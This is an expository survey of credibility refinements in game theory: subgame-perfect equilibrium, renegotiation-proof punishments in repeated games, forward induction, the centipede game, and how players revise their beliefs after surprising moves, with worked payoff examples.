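| **C** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **E** | 5, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a single round, (D,D) and (E,E) are equilibria, but (C,C) is not, because either player could get 5 by switching to E. Suppose the players plan to play C in the first round, then E if both complied and D otherwise.

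| What a player does in the first round | Second round | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with C | (E,E) | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Deviates to E | (D,D), as threatened | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Deviates to E | (E,E) anyway | 5 + 3 = 8 |

A player who deviates gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second, so both players comply. The promise of (E,E) would not be enough to make them comply without the threat of (D,D). Since (E,E) and (D,D) are both equilibria of the second round, the plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

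But after a breach, both players would rather have 3 from (E,E) than 1 from (D,D), and the second round is the same game whatever happened in the first. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray, 2006) uses the same payoffs to show how this can undermine the plan. If the players can talk only at the start, they might agree on the plan and later punish a breach because each expects the other to do so. If they can talk again between rounds, both do better by agreeing to ignore the breach. Each can foresee this, so each would deviate in the first round. The best they can then achieve is (E,E) twice, for a total of 6 each, which is 1 less than each would get under the plan.

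### Punishments that hurt the punisher

Ismail's refinement compares equivalent subgames of a repeated game, which are those that begin in the same period and so have the same rounds left. A credible equilibrium is an SPE in which any player whose plan differs between two equivalent subgames gets the same payoff in both. In the example, each player switches from E to D after a breach and gets 1 instead of 3, so the original plan is not a credible equilibrium. Every such game has a credible equilibrium, because the players can ignore the past and follow the same equilibrium after every history.

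*Subgame Credible Nash Equilibrium* (Seven, 2022, revised November 2025) relaxes the condition. A player's payoff may now rise when the plan changes, but it must not fall below what the player would get without the punishment.

With two players, the two versions of the condition differ less than they seem to, because both allow only punishments that the punisher is indifferent about carrying out. A punishment deters a player only if it lowers that player's payoff. If the condition covers the deviator as well as the punisher, the deviator's plan must therefore be the same after a breach as after compliance. The punisher's two plans are then both best replies to that plan, so they give the punisher the same payoff. In one of Ismail's examples, the column player always plays B, and the row player rewards or punishes by choosing between two actions that are equally good for the row player.

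### Does cooperation collapse in the prisoner's dilemma?

Ismail claims that if each round has a unique Nash equilibrium, the only credible equilibrium is to play it every time. For a fixed number of rounds, SPE already implies this. The claim matters for games without a last round, such as the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. These are typical payoffs for one round:

| | Cooperate | Fink |
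|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Fink** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Finking always yields 1 more than cooperating, so a single round ends in (0,0). If the game is repeated forever and the players are patient enough, a well-known SPE has both cooperate until someone finks and then fink forever. Ismail rejects this equilibrium because the punisher gets 0 per round instead of 2, and concludes that only permanent finking is credible, however patient the players are.

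The objection to permanent punishment is sound under Ismail's definition, but players can still reward each other if they take turns. In odd rounds, player 2 finks and player 1 decides whether to help by cooperating. In even rounds, they swap roles. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Player 1 helps in the first round. After that, the player whose turn it is helps for certain if the other helped in the previous round, and with probability 1/2 if not.

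Suppose a payoff in the next round is worth two-thirds as much as the same payoff now. Helping lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the chance of being helped next time from 1/2 to 1. The higher chance is worth 1.5 next round, or 1 now, so the helper is always indifferent between helping and finking. The other player finks, which gives a higher payoff in that round and has no effect on later ones. The plan is therefore an SPE. One player helps the other in every round, yet the plan also meets Ismail's condition, because when the round begins only the helper's plan depends on the past, and the helper gets the same payoff either way.

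Ismail's proof assumes that a deviator's later payoff cannot change, but the definition fixes a player's payoff only when that player's own plan changes. In the example, the deviator's plan stays the same while the other player's response varies. The revision also claims uniqueness, but the example satisfies its weaker condition too. A stricter definition that compared odd rounds with even ones would exclude the example, since the players' plans and payoffs differ between odd and even rounds.

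### The claim about perfect information

Ismail also claims that every SPE is credible in games of perfect information, arguing that all best responses in a subgame lead to the same payoffs. This is true for the player choosing between them, but not necessarily for the other players.

Megiddo's Indifference game, in which each player's payoff depends only on the other's choice, is a test case. Suppose player 2 first chooses between two identical copies of the game. In the left copy, player 2 plans to reward a friendly choice and punish an unfriendly one, so player 1 makes the friendly choice and the payoffs are (1,1). In the right copy, player 2 plans the reverse, so player 1 makes the unfriendly choice and the payoffs are (1,0). Player 2 therefore picks the left copy, which gives player 2 a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

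This is an SPE, since both continuations are equilibria and player 2 prefers 1 to 0. But player 2 plans differently in two equivalent subgames and gets a different payoff in each, so the SPE is not a credible equilibrium. Ismail's claim needs an assumption such as the absence of relevant ties, which would give each copy a single SPE. A single Indifference game contains no equivalent subgames, so Ismail's condition rules out none of its equilibria.

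### Punishments the players would not agree to drop

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue that if negotiation at the start leads players to a good equilibrium, negotiation after a breach should do the same. They call an SPE weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations would make both players better off than another of its continuations. Bernheim and Ray independently proposed the same condition in 1989.

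Permanent finking fails this test as a punishment because both players would rather return to cooperation. The cheater can instead make amends by cooperating for one round while the victim finks, which gives the cheater −1 and the victim 3. Both then return to cooperation. If the cheater finks during the punishment round, the punishment starts again.

A player who cheats gains 1 now but loses 3 in the next round, getting −1 instead of 2. A cheater who refuses to make amends also gains 1, getting 0 instead of −1, and again loses 3 in the next round. Neither is worthwhile if a payoff in the next round is worth at least a third as much as the same payoff now. The victim gets 3 instead of 2 during the punishment, so does not want to cancel it. The cheater's promise to make amends is believable, even from someone who has just broken an agreement, because keeping it is in the cheater's interest.

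Ismail's condition rules out this arrangement because both players' plans and payoffs change after a breach, but renegotiation-proofness allows it because the change benefits one of the players.

Farrell and Maskin's main theorem generalizes the method. To punish a player, the others need a pair of actions that meets two requirements. Even the cheater's best reply must yield less than the cheater gets under the agreement, and the victim must get at least as much as under the agreement. If such a pair exists for punishing each player, sufficiently patient players can sustain the agreement. Their examples show how much cooperation this allows:

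| Game | What patient players can sustain |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Any feasible average payoffs that give both players more than 0 |
| Two firms choosing quantities | Maximum joint profit, if each firm gets more than 1/9 of it |
| Two firms choosing prices | Maximum joint profit, if each firm gets more than about 32% of it |
| A version of stone-paper-scissors | Only the one-round equilibrium |

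In the prisoner's dilemma, renegotiation affects how players punish each other but not which payoffs patient players can reach. For the two firms, it also limits how unequally they can divide the profit. A firm with a very small share has little to lose, and punishments harsh enough to deter it from cheating would also hurt its rival.

In one version of stone-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they choose the same thing. Taking turns to win would give each player 1/2 on average, while the one-round equilibrium gives each 1/3. But a player can limit the opponent's winnings only by randomizing, which limits the player's own winnings at least as much, so no punishment can hurt one player without hurting the other. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that such games are exceptional. For almost all payoffs,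 patient players in a finite two-player game have a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that is efficient, meaning that no feasible alternative is better for both.

Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found an error in one step of the theorem's proof, but the stated conditions still hold. The example of making amends does not depend on that step, since we can check each player's incentives directly.

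### A lender who does not mind punishing

For a fixed number of periods, Ray applies the same idea backwards from the last period. At each step, the players keep an equilibrium only if no other available equilibrium is better for both of them. They use the equilibria they keep as the possible rewards and punishments for the period before.

In Ray's example, a lender decides which of two projects a borrower can invest in. Suppose the lender charges 25% interest whichever project is chosen, the borrower earns 50% on project A and 25% on project B, and the penalty for default is 125. In the last period, the borrower will repay a loan of up to 100, since repaying it with interest costs no more than the penalty.

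In the period before the final loan, the lender can promise project A after repayment and threaten project B after default. If the final loan is 100, getting A rather than B is worth 25 to the borrower, who will now repay up to 120. The lender loses nothing by choosing B, so it has no reason to renegotiate.

This changes if project B can absorb at most 110. In the second-to-last period, both players then prefer a loan of 120 for A to a smaller one for B, so B is no longer a credible punishment. One period earlier, the lender therefore has nothing to threaten the borrower with, and the largest loan falls back to 100. B can absorb a loan of that size, so it is a credible punishment again, and the period before can support 120. Over a longer game, the loans alternate between 120 and 100, so the players lose some cooperation every other period even though nobody has defaulted.

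### Breaches that reveal a plan

Players may also abandon a punishment without talking, if they can tell from the breach what the deviator intends to do next. *Signaling, Forward Induction, and Stability in Finitely Repeated Games* (Osborne 1990) studies when this is possible. In the simplest example, (T,L) gives both players 1, (B,R) gives both 3, and the other combinations give both 0. The players play this game twice and expect (T,L) both times, for a total of 2 each.

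If player 1 deviates to B in the first round, player 1 gets nothing in that round and can gain overall only if (B,R) is played in the next round. Player 2 can therefore expect B and should reply with R. Player 1 then ends up with 3 in total and gains by deviating, so the original equilibrium fails.

Osborne calls a deviation convincing if exactly one continuation leaves the deviator at least as well off as complying, that continuation makes the deviator strictly better off, and the other player always does worse by departing from it. He proves that an equilibrium path is not stable, in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense, if a player has a convincing deviation from it. Suppose the players repeat this coordination game a fixed number of times and play one of its pure-strategy equilibria in each round. Every such sequence is an SPE path, but a stable one can include (T,L) at most once, so the average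 payoff on a stable path approaches 3 as the game gets longer.

Similar reasoning undermines the plan in Ismail's game. A player who expects a total of 7 from complying but takes 5 in the first round needs more than 2 in the second to gain from deviating. D yields at most 1, and C never yields more than E. The other player should therefore expect the deviator to play E and should also play E, which gives the deviator a total of 8. As in Ray's version, the players drop the punishment, but here neither has to propose doing so.

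Forward induction can rule out a renegotiation-proof outcome when the players prefer different equilibria. Suppose they play the coordination game from the outside-option example twice, without the outside option, and expect (B,R) both times. Player 1 gets 2 in total and player 2 gets 6. This passes Ray's test for renegotiation-proofness, because any alternative that helps player 1 hurts player 2. But if player 1 plays T in the first round, giving up 1, the loss is worthwhile only if they play (T,L) in the second. Player 2 should then play L, so Osborne's forward-induction argument rules out the original sequence. It allows sequences in which the players take turns getting their favorite outcome.

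The argument weakens with a third round. Suppose the players expect (B,R), (B,R) and then (T,L), which is worth 5 to player 1. Player 1 could give up the first payoff in the hope of getting (T,L) twice. Player 2 may understand this and still play R in the second round, giving up a payoff of 1 to show that she wants (B,R) in the third. Player 1 therefore cannot count on player 2 to play L, and Osborne finds that the original sequence is stable.

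More equilibria can also make a breach ambiguous. Suppose three coordination outcomes give each player 1, 3 and 7 respectively, and the players expect 1, 1 and then 7 over three rounds. A player who gives up the first payoff might be hoping for 3 and then 7, 7 and then 3, or 7 twice, and the other player cannot tell which. Osborne concludes that players often find it hard to signal clearly without a language, although letting them publicly throw away some of their payoff can help.

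### Can players start again after a breach?

The case for renegotiation depends on players being able to change course together. In Ismail's game, a player who expects D after a breach does best to play D, since E would yield nothing. Carrying out the punishment lowers this player's payoff by 2 only relative to an outcome that neither player can reach alone. Ismail's condition concerns each player's own payoff, but the objection to this punishment also relies on both players switching.

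Farrell and Maskin argue that if players trust each other to coordinate on a good equilibrium at the start, it is inconsistent to suppose that they lose this ability after a breach. One possible reply is that a breach is evidence about the deviator, who may be less believable when proposing a new agreement, as Catonini's doubts about a deviator's promises suggest.

How much this matters depends on the payoffs. After a breach in Ismail's game, E is better than D for a player who thinks the other will play E with probability above 1/4. A player who intends to play D also has no reason to propose (E,E), because they would get 0 if the other believed the proposal and played E, but 1 if the other played D. If the players can talk, then, talking should work fairly well, and the threat of (D,D) looks weak.

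The threat would be stronger if the second round were Aumann's game, with (9,9) as the reward and (7,7) as the punishment. By Aumann's argument, a proposal to start again would reveal little about what the proposer intended to play. After a recent breach, a player could easily trust the other too little to risk playing for (9,9). Both might then carry out the punishment even though both would prefer to drop it.

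Weak renegotiation-proofness also assumes that the players can switch only to continuations of the equilibrium they are already in. If they always fink in the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium has only one continuation, so it passes the test even though both would be better off cooperating. Farrell and Maskin's stronger version also lets the players switch to other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibria, but in some games no equilibrium passes it.

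Farrell and Maskin want the past to have some influence, because players who always treated it as irrelevant could never punish anyone, and repetition could not support cooperation. As a compromise, they let past behaviour decide between continuations when the players disagree about which is better, but not hold the players to one that both want to leave. So when a cheater has to make amends, the players must agree that the breach determines who gets the better continuation. The cheater would prefer to return to cooperation at once and could propose it, but the victim would lose 1 by accepting.

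## Whether the refinements describe rational reasoning

Under all of these concepts, a promise's credibility depends on what its maker would do when it fell due, even if that moment never comes. This is straightforward in a game with two moves. Battigalli and Bonanno (1999), in *Recent results on belief, knowledge and the epistemic foundations of game theory*, discuss a market game like Selten's, in which player 1 stays out because player 2 threatens to fight. Player 1 believes the statement "if I enter, player 2 will fight". In elementary logic, an if-statement is true whenever its first half is false, so this one is true because player 1 stays out. The argument against the threat uses "if" in a different sense, to describe what would happen if player 1 did enter. In that sense, the statement is false because a rational player 2 would accommodate.

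Nobody disputes this conclusion, because player 1 only has to believe that player 2 is rational, and player 2 needs no opinion about player 1. The same is true of the trust game. Disputes begin in games with a third move, where a player has to decide whether to rely on someone who has already done something unexpected.

### Why assume rationality after an irrational move?

The standard example is the centipede game, which Rosenthal introduced in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981). The economist Philip Reny's short version starts with one dollar on a table. Two players alternate turns. On each turn, the player either takes all the money, which ends the game, or leaves it, and the pot grows by a dollar.

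| Decision | Who decides | Payoffs from taking the money |
|---|---|---|
| First | Player 1 | 1, 0 |
| Second | Player 2 | 0, 2 |
| Third | Player 1 | 3, 0 |

If player 1 leaves the three dollars at the end, player 2 gets them. Player 1 could therefore promise, "If you leave the two dollars, I will leave you three." The promise is empty by backward induction, because player 1 would take the three. Player 2 therefore takes the two, and player 1 takes the one at the start.

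Suppose player 2 was certain that player 1 would take the dollar, but he leaves it. Battigalli and Bonanno point out that she may conclude he is probably irrational and might really leave her the three dollars. If she thinks the probability of this is above 2/3, she does better to leave the two. If player 1 thought the probability that she would leave them was above 1/3, he was right to leave the dollar. Both players are then rational, and when the game began each was certain that the other was rational, certain that the other was certain of this, and so on. Common belief in rationality at the start therefore does not imply backward induction.

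One might try to repair the argument by assuming that the players keep this common belief throughout the game. Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, argues that this is impossible. In the three-dollar game, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. If player 2 still believes that player 1 is rational after he leaves the dollar, she expects him to take the three, so she takes the two.
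2. If player 1 believes that player 2 is rational and would still believe in his rationality, he expects her to take the two, so he takes the dollar.
3. If player 1 leaves the dollar, then either he is irrational or he did not believe these things about player 2.

Player 2 therefore has to give up part of the common belief once she sees the dollar still on the table. Reny concludes that players who know this can rationally depart from subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE). The economist Ken Binmore had questioned backward induction on similar grounds in 1987, and later wrote that most theorists had accepted his claim about what rational players might do after a deviation. Kaushik Basu raised a related objection to extensive-form rationalizability (EFR).

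Reny's argument shows that player 2 must give up one of her assumptions about player 1, but not which one. She can stop believing that he is rational, in which case she may rely on his promise. Or she can keep that belief and conclude that he misjudged her, perhaps because he hoped she would leave the two dollars. A rational player 1 would then take the three dollars, so she should not rely on the promise. EFR requires the second response, which is why it agrees with backward induction here.

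### Does common knowledge of rationality imply backward induction?

Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that common knowledge of rationality implies the backward induction outcome in games of perfect information. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* sets out the theorem for games without relevant ties. Each possible state in the model specifies a complete strategy for every player. A player knows something if it is true in every state that the player cannot rule out, so nobody can know anything false. A player is rational if, at each of their decision points, there is no other strategy that they know would give them a higher payoff from that point on.

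The proof works backwards. In the three-dollar game, player 1 is rational, so he plans to take the three dollars. Player 2 knows he is rational, so she knows his plan and plans to take the two. Player 1 knows her plan too, so he takes the one. The assumption can be satisfied, since it holds in a model with a single state in which everyone follows the SPE.

The definition of rationality is the controversial part. It covers decision points that the players know they will never reach, and it judges a plan for such a point by what the player knows in the actual state. Player 2 knows that player 1 will take the first dollar. Her plan to take the two dollars is rational given this knowledge, but she would have to carry it out only if player 1 had not taken the first dollar, which contradicts what she knew.

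The philosopher Robert Stalnaker built a model in which common knowledge of rationality does not lead to the backward-induction outcome. He accepted counterfactual reasoning itself, writing in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996) that any deliberation requires people to consider situations they know will never arise. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2000) showed that Stalnaker's theorem and Robert Aumann's opposing theorem are both correct, because the two interpret "if the player were to reach this point" differently. Halpern's framework adds a rule that picks, for each decision point, the nearest state in which play reaches it. Stalnaker judges the player's choice in that state, where the other players' plans may differ from their actual ones.

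An earlier game shows what this changes. Player 1 can stop with (2,2) or let player 2 decide. Player 2 can stop with (1,1) or return the move to player 1, who then chooses between (3,3) and (0,0). Suppose that the players always know which of these states they are in:

| State | Player 1's plan | Player 2's plan | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual state | Stop, but choose (3,3) if the last decision comes | Stop | 2, 2 |
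| The nearest state in which player 2 decides | Continue, then choose (0,0) | Stop | 1, 1 |
| The nearest state in which player 1 decides again | Continue, then choose (3,3) | Return the move | 3, 3 |

By Stalnaker's standard, every choice is rational in the state where the player would have to make it. Player 2 is right to stop in the second state, because player 1 would choose (0,0) there. Player 1 is therefore right to stop in the actual state, although the SPE would give both players 3. By Aumann's standard, player 2 is irrational in the actual state, because player 1 plans to choose (3,3) there, so player 2 should return the move.

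Player 1 could promise to choose (3,3), and in the actual state he would keep that promise. The two standards differ on whether player 2 should still trust him if he let her decide. The answer depends on whether letting her decide would be a sign that he is the kind of person who chooses (0,0), which logic alone does not settle.

Aumann considered the counterfactual objection unsound, but he also showed how to avoid it in one game. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) assumes only common knowledge that players choose rationally at the points they actually reach. Ann and Bob alternate, and the payoffs from ending the game are (2,1), (1,4), (4,3), (3,6) and so on. Suppose that the third decision is the latest one that play could reach. Ann then ends the game there, and Bob gets 3. But Bob must have known at the second decision that Ann would do this, and he could have had 4 by ending the game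 himself. So the third decision cannot be the latest one. The same reasoning rules out the second, so Ann ends the game at the first.

Aumann's proof depends on judging each choice by what the player knows when making it. The proof would fail if he judged the choice by what the player knew at the start. In his example with three decisions, Ann and Bob both pass at their first opportunity. At the start, Bob does not know whether he will get to move, so he also does not know that passing would lower his final payoff.

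The 1998 result covers only the centipede game, and Aumann says that the weaker assumption does not generally lead to backward induction. The result also leaves open what Bob would do if Ann passed, which we would need to know to tell whether he would rely on a promise from her.

Both of Aumann's results also depend on players never being certain of anything false. In Battigalli and Bonanno's story, player 2 was wrongly certain that player 1 would take the dollar. *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information* (2004) uses beliefs, which can be false, instead of knowledge. It shows that common belief in rationality before the game, even if true, does not guarantee backward induction, but that a condition on the beliefs players hold when they have to move does.

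Bonanno's (2014) *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction* gives such a condition without using strategies or counterfactuals. Its model describes only what players actually do and what they believe at the time. The condition is essentially Perea's common belief in future rationality, under which players always expect each other to choose rationally from then on. If player 2 ever gets to move in the three-dollar game, she expects player 1 to take the three dollars, so she takes the two.

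This avoids Reny's contradiction, because player 2 can form beliefs about the future without having to explain what player 1 has already done. But the condition also prevents her from learning anything about his later choices from his first one. She can easily accept this if she thinks he slipped, but she may not if all she knows is that he gave up a dollar for no apparent reason.

### Pretending to be irrational

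A rational player may have a reason to imitate irrational behaviour if it can make others change their plans. *A Paradox of Sequential Rationality* (Rasmusen, 2009) describes a player who combines this imitation with a threat. Player 1 can choose B, with payoffs of (2,1), or A. After A, player 2 can choose D, for (3,1), or C, which lets player 1 choose between E, for (0,0), and F. Player 1 prefers F to E, and player 2 prefers F to D, so by backward induction player 2 would answer A with C. That is worse for player 1 than B, so he chooses B.

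Player 1 announces that he will choose A, and that he will choose E if player 2 answers with C. She replies that he is too rational to choose E. But he then chooses A, which a rational player was not supposed to do. If this makes her doubt his rationality, she may play safe with D. In that case he gets 3, so choosing A was rational.

Battigalli discusses the same worry about EFR. The following payoffs have the structure of his example. Player 1 can end the game with A. Otherwise he chooses L or R, and player 2 replies without seeing which he chose.

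| | Player 2 plays l | Player 2 plays r |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays L** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays R** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

R always gives player 1 less than A. So if player 2 has to move, under EFR she infers that he chose L, and she plays l. L would then give him nothing, so he chooses A. But he might choose L in the hope that player 2 will think him irrational, suspect that he chose R, and play r, which would give him 2, his best payoff.

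The trick is less useful if player 2 also knows about it. Suppose that 1% of the people in player 1's position really choose R. If all the others chose L, player 2 would almost certainly be facing L and would play l. If none of the others chose L, she would be facing R and would play r, and each of them would want to switch to L. In equilibrium, the rational ones choose L about 1% of the time and A otherwise. Player 2 then thinks L and R equally likely and plays l half the time. Pretending to be irrational by choosing L therefore brings an average of 1, the same as A. It could still work against a player 2 who has not thought of it.

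Battigalli accepts that EFR, like most theories of such games, ignores or "sterilizes" attempts to manipulate beliefs. He argues that this does not make EFR contradictory, because it only restricts how players revise their beliefs and does not require them to keep sharing the theory after a surprise. Player 2 assumes that player 1 has not chosen a strictly dominated strategy, which is the least she can assume to regard him as rational. Player 1 expects her to assume this, so he cannot expect to fool her.

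His reply removes the contradiction, but it does not give player 2 a reason to prefer "he chose L and misjudged me" to "he is irrational and chose R". If she has often met people who choose dominated strategies, the second explanation may be better. Battigalli himself calls some of EFR's predictions unintuitive, such as the prediction that players never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds.

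### Mistake or intention

General principles of belief revision offer limited guidance on what to believe after a surprise. Battigalli and Bonanno describe the principle of belief persistence, under which people should keep as many of their old beliefs as new evidence allows. If the evidence rules out only some of the possibilities a person was considering, the person should go on considering the others and add no new ones. But a surprise rules out all of them, and the rule then does not restrict what the person believes next.

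Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, treats players' policies for revising their beliefs separately from their initial beliefs. Whether a choice is rational depends on both. Rosenthal had already listed several reasons why someone might depart from backward induction. The player may have made a mistake or decided that analysing the whole game was not worth the effort, may be unsure about the payoffs, or may have a different view of what is rational.

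A theory can also keep both backward induction and the assumption that the other player is rational. In *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction* (Perea 2004), players who see an unexpected move still believe that the opponent is acting optimally, but change their beliefs about what the opponent wants as little as possible. If player 1 leaves the first dollar, player 2 might suppose that he would rather see her get two dollars than take one himself. She has no reason to doubt that he would prefer three dollars to nothing, so she takes the two.

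These explanations lead to the following replies in the three-dollar game and in the outside-option game, where player 1 gives up a sure 2 by going In and player 2 then chooses L or R:

| How player 2 explains the surprise | Reply in the three-dollar game | Reply in the outside-option game |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 slipped, but will be rational from now on | Take the two | L or R, depending on what she thinks he will play |
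| Player 1 is rational and meant to do it | Take the two | L |
| Player 1 is irrational | Take or leave | L or R |
| Player 1 wants something else | Take, if she revises her beliefs as little as possible | L or R, depending on what he wants |

In the three-dollar game, the same reply is justified whether the move was a slip or deliberate, so the dispute between backward and forward induction does not matter. The real alternative to both explanations is that the player is irrational. The dispute matters a great deal in the outside-option game, because player 1's plan to play B is believable if In was a slip but not if player 1 chose it deliberately.

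Player 2 cannot tell from a single move which explanation is correct. Suppose she thinks that 10% of people go In on purpose to play T. The other 90% mean to stay out and would play B after In, but 2% of them go In by accident. If player 1 goes In, the probability that he will play T is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.018), or about 85%. Player 2 should play L, which is her better reply when the probability of T is above 75%. If she thinks that only 5% go In on purpose, the probability of T falls to about 72% and she should play R. Her best reply to the same move therefore depends on how common she thinks deliberate and accidental entry are, which she has to learn outside the game.

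A longer game can provide more evidence. If each move has an independent 1% chance of being a slip, someone will leave money on the table three times in a row by accident only once in a million cases. After three such moves, player 2 should look for another explanation. But she still cannot tell from the moves whether the other player is irrational, generous or counting on her to leave money too.

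*Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games* (Battigalli, Catonini and Manili, 2021) compares three increasingly strict standards for revising beliefs. In its main example, Isa chooses Left or Right while Joe chooses whether to quit. Isa is certain that he will quit, but he continues. She learns the same thing about Joe whichever side she chose, yet the loosest standard allows her to expect different behaviour from him after Left than after Right. The two stricter standards rule this out, and the strictest also requires her beliefs to be consistent with one another, as if she could consider any hypothesis about his strategy in advance.

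The choice of standard does not affect EFR's predictions. Once Isa has chosen Right, what she would have believed after Left makes no difference to her next move. Battigalli and colleagues argue that the same is true of backwards rationalizability, which allows player 2 to treat a surprise as a slip. Each concept keeps its own predictions under all three standards, so making players more consistent does not make the two concepts' predictions more alike.

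The result does also answer the complaint that these theories require too much self-knowledge of players. Isa doesn't need to predict how she would react to a surprise. She can choose Right because she expects Joe to quit, and think again if he continues. Battigalli and colleagues note one exception, when players share further restrictions on their beliefs, such as a convention about who gives way. The standard of consistency may then affect the prediction.

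### Slight doubts about payoffs

So far, we have assumed that players are certain of each other's payoffs unless a surprise makes them reconsider. In 1988, Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine showed that even slight doubt about payoffs can justify equilibria that refinements rule out.

For example, suppose that in the outside-option game one player 1 in a thousand has unusual tastes and most prefers to go In and play B, whatever player 2 does. All the others have the usual payoffs. In one equilibrium, the usual players stay out and only the unusual ones go In. If player 2 sees In, she therefore expects B and plays R. A usual player 1 would then get at most 1 from going In, so he stays out and gets 2. Everyone strictly prefers to follow this plan, and the outcome is (2,2) in 999 cases out of 1,000.

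Forward induction eliminated the equilibrium in which player 1 stays Out by arguing that nobody would go In to play B. If there is a slight chance that player 1 is someone who would, that equilibrium survives. The usual players stay Out, so only these people go In, however rare they are, and player 2 expects B. The equilibrium in which the usual players go In and play T also survives, because player 2 is then almost certain of T. With this slight doubt, forward induction no longer selects between the two outcomes.

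Slight uncertainty can even restore an empty threat, depending on what the players are unsure about. Take the earlier market game with a single incumbent, where player 1 wants to enter only if player 2 is likely to accommodate. If one incumbent in a thousand enjoys fighting, player 1 still enters, because the others would accommodate. Suppose instead that one market in a thousand is unusual. In such a market, player 1 profits from entering even if there is a fight, and the incumbent does better by fighting. Only player 1 knows which kind of market it is. There is an equilibrium in which player 1 enters only the unusual markets. The incumbent takes entry as a sign that the market is unusual and fights, so player 1 stays out of the usual ones.

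The same approach does not make the promise credible in the original trust game, where player 2 gets 3 from taking everything and 2 from returning a share. For the promise to usually work, player 1 would usually have to trust player 2. Being trusted would then not signal anything unusual, so player 2 would take everything. Rare exceptions can strongly affect what people believe after a rare event, but they have little effect on beliefs after a common one. Promises and threats that would have to be carried out off the equilibrium path are therefore much more sensitive to such doubts than those carried out on it.

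In *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, Wang (2026) asks which refinements survive small changes in players' beliefs. A solution concept is robust if, whenever it rules out a strategy, it also rules it out for players with almost the same beliefs. Wang starts from weak rationalizability, which assumes only that players are rational and that this is common belief when the game begins. Battigalli and Bonanno's story about the dollar on the table fits this assumption. Weak rationalizability is robust, so Wang looks for ways to strengthen it while keeping it robust.

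Earlier research had found little scope for robust refinements, but it allowed so many possible payoffs that any strategy could make sense under some of them. Wang lets the theorist choose the list of possible payoffs. The players agree on this list but may be unsure which payoffs on it are the actual ones and what the others believe about them. EFR is a robust refinement of weak rationalizability whatever the list, but if the list is as varied as in the earlier research, EFR excludes nothing that weak rationalizability allows.

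In the outside-option game, the result depends on whether the list includes someone who wants to go In and play B. If the players agree that nobody could have such tastes, player 2 can infer from In that player 1 will play T, even if she has small doubts about other matters. If the list includes such a person, player 2 can explain In by supposing that she has met one, even if she had thought this practically impossible. The argument for EFR therefore requires the players to rule out some tastes altogether, though it does not require them to be certain about payoffs.

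Doubts can also make a prediction sharper. In one of Wang's applications, two players choose actions in what looks like a simultaneous game, but are unsure whether one can observe the other's choice. If they agree that player 1 cannot observe player 2's choice, the strongest robust prediction is the outcome player 1 would get by moving first and being observed, provided that outcome is unique. In the coordination game that follows In, that outcome is (T,L), and player 1 would not need to give up an outside option to obtain it.

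### Could beliefs replace solution concepts?

Since so much depends on what players believe about each other, one could study those beliefs directly instead of using solution concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* quotes Stalnaker's statement of this view: "There is no special concept of rationality for decision making" when the results depend on several people. On this view, a rational player treats other people's actions as uncertain facts, like the weather, forms beliefs about them, and chooses the best response. *Taboo "equilibrium"*, by DiGiovanni, applies this view to bargaining between AI systems that may have reason to commit themselves before learning each other's plans.

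Rosenthal proposed much the same thing for games in which players see all earlier moves. He asked people to imagine being player 1 and choosing between a sure sum and a gamble on player 2's decision. If they gambled, player 2 would pick either nothing for both players or a million dollars for player 1 and one dollar for player 2. Player 2 gains a dollar from the second option, so a promise to pick it is credible under every concept in this literature. In the SPE, player 1 therefore gambles whenever the sure sum is below a million. Most of the people Rosenthal asked wanted to know more about player 2. When he told them only that player 2 was very sensible and that both players would remain anonymous, they always named a sum below a million at which they would stop gambling.

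On this approach, player 1 should estimate the probability that player 2 will keep the promise, as if player 2 were a lottery. If player 1 cares only about average winnings and thinks the probability is 95%, they should take any sure sum above $950,000.

Small doubts of this kind can add up. Rosenthal assumes, for illustration, that players choose the better of two actions with a probability of 0.5 plus 0.4 times the difference in payoffs, capped at 1. At the last decision of his centipede game, player 2 gets 11 from stopping and 10 from continuing, so she stops with a probability of 90%. One step earlier, player 1 gets 8 from stopping. Continuing brings him 7 if player 2 stops and 10 if she does not, an average of 7.3, so he stops with a probability of 78%. One step before that, player 2 stops with a probability of about 64%. Further back, the players are certain to continue, whereas backward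 induction with perfectly reliable players has them stop at every step.

Rosenthal applies the same idea to Selten's puzzle about threats. A chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one possible entrant in each, one after another. Fighting an entrant always costs the store money in that town, so in the SPE everyone enters and the store never fights. But if the last entrant is slightly unsure that the store will give in, the store has a little less to lose by fighting the one before. Going back through the towns, the doubt can grow until many of the early entrants stay out.

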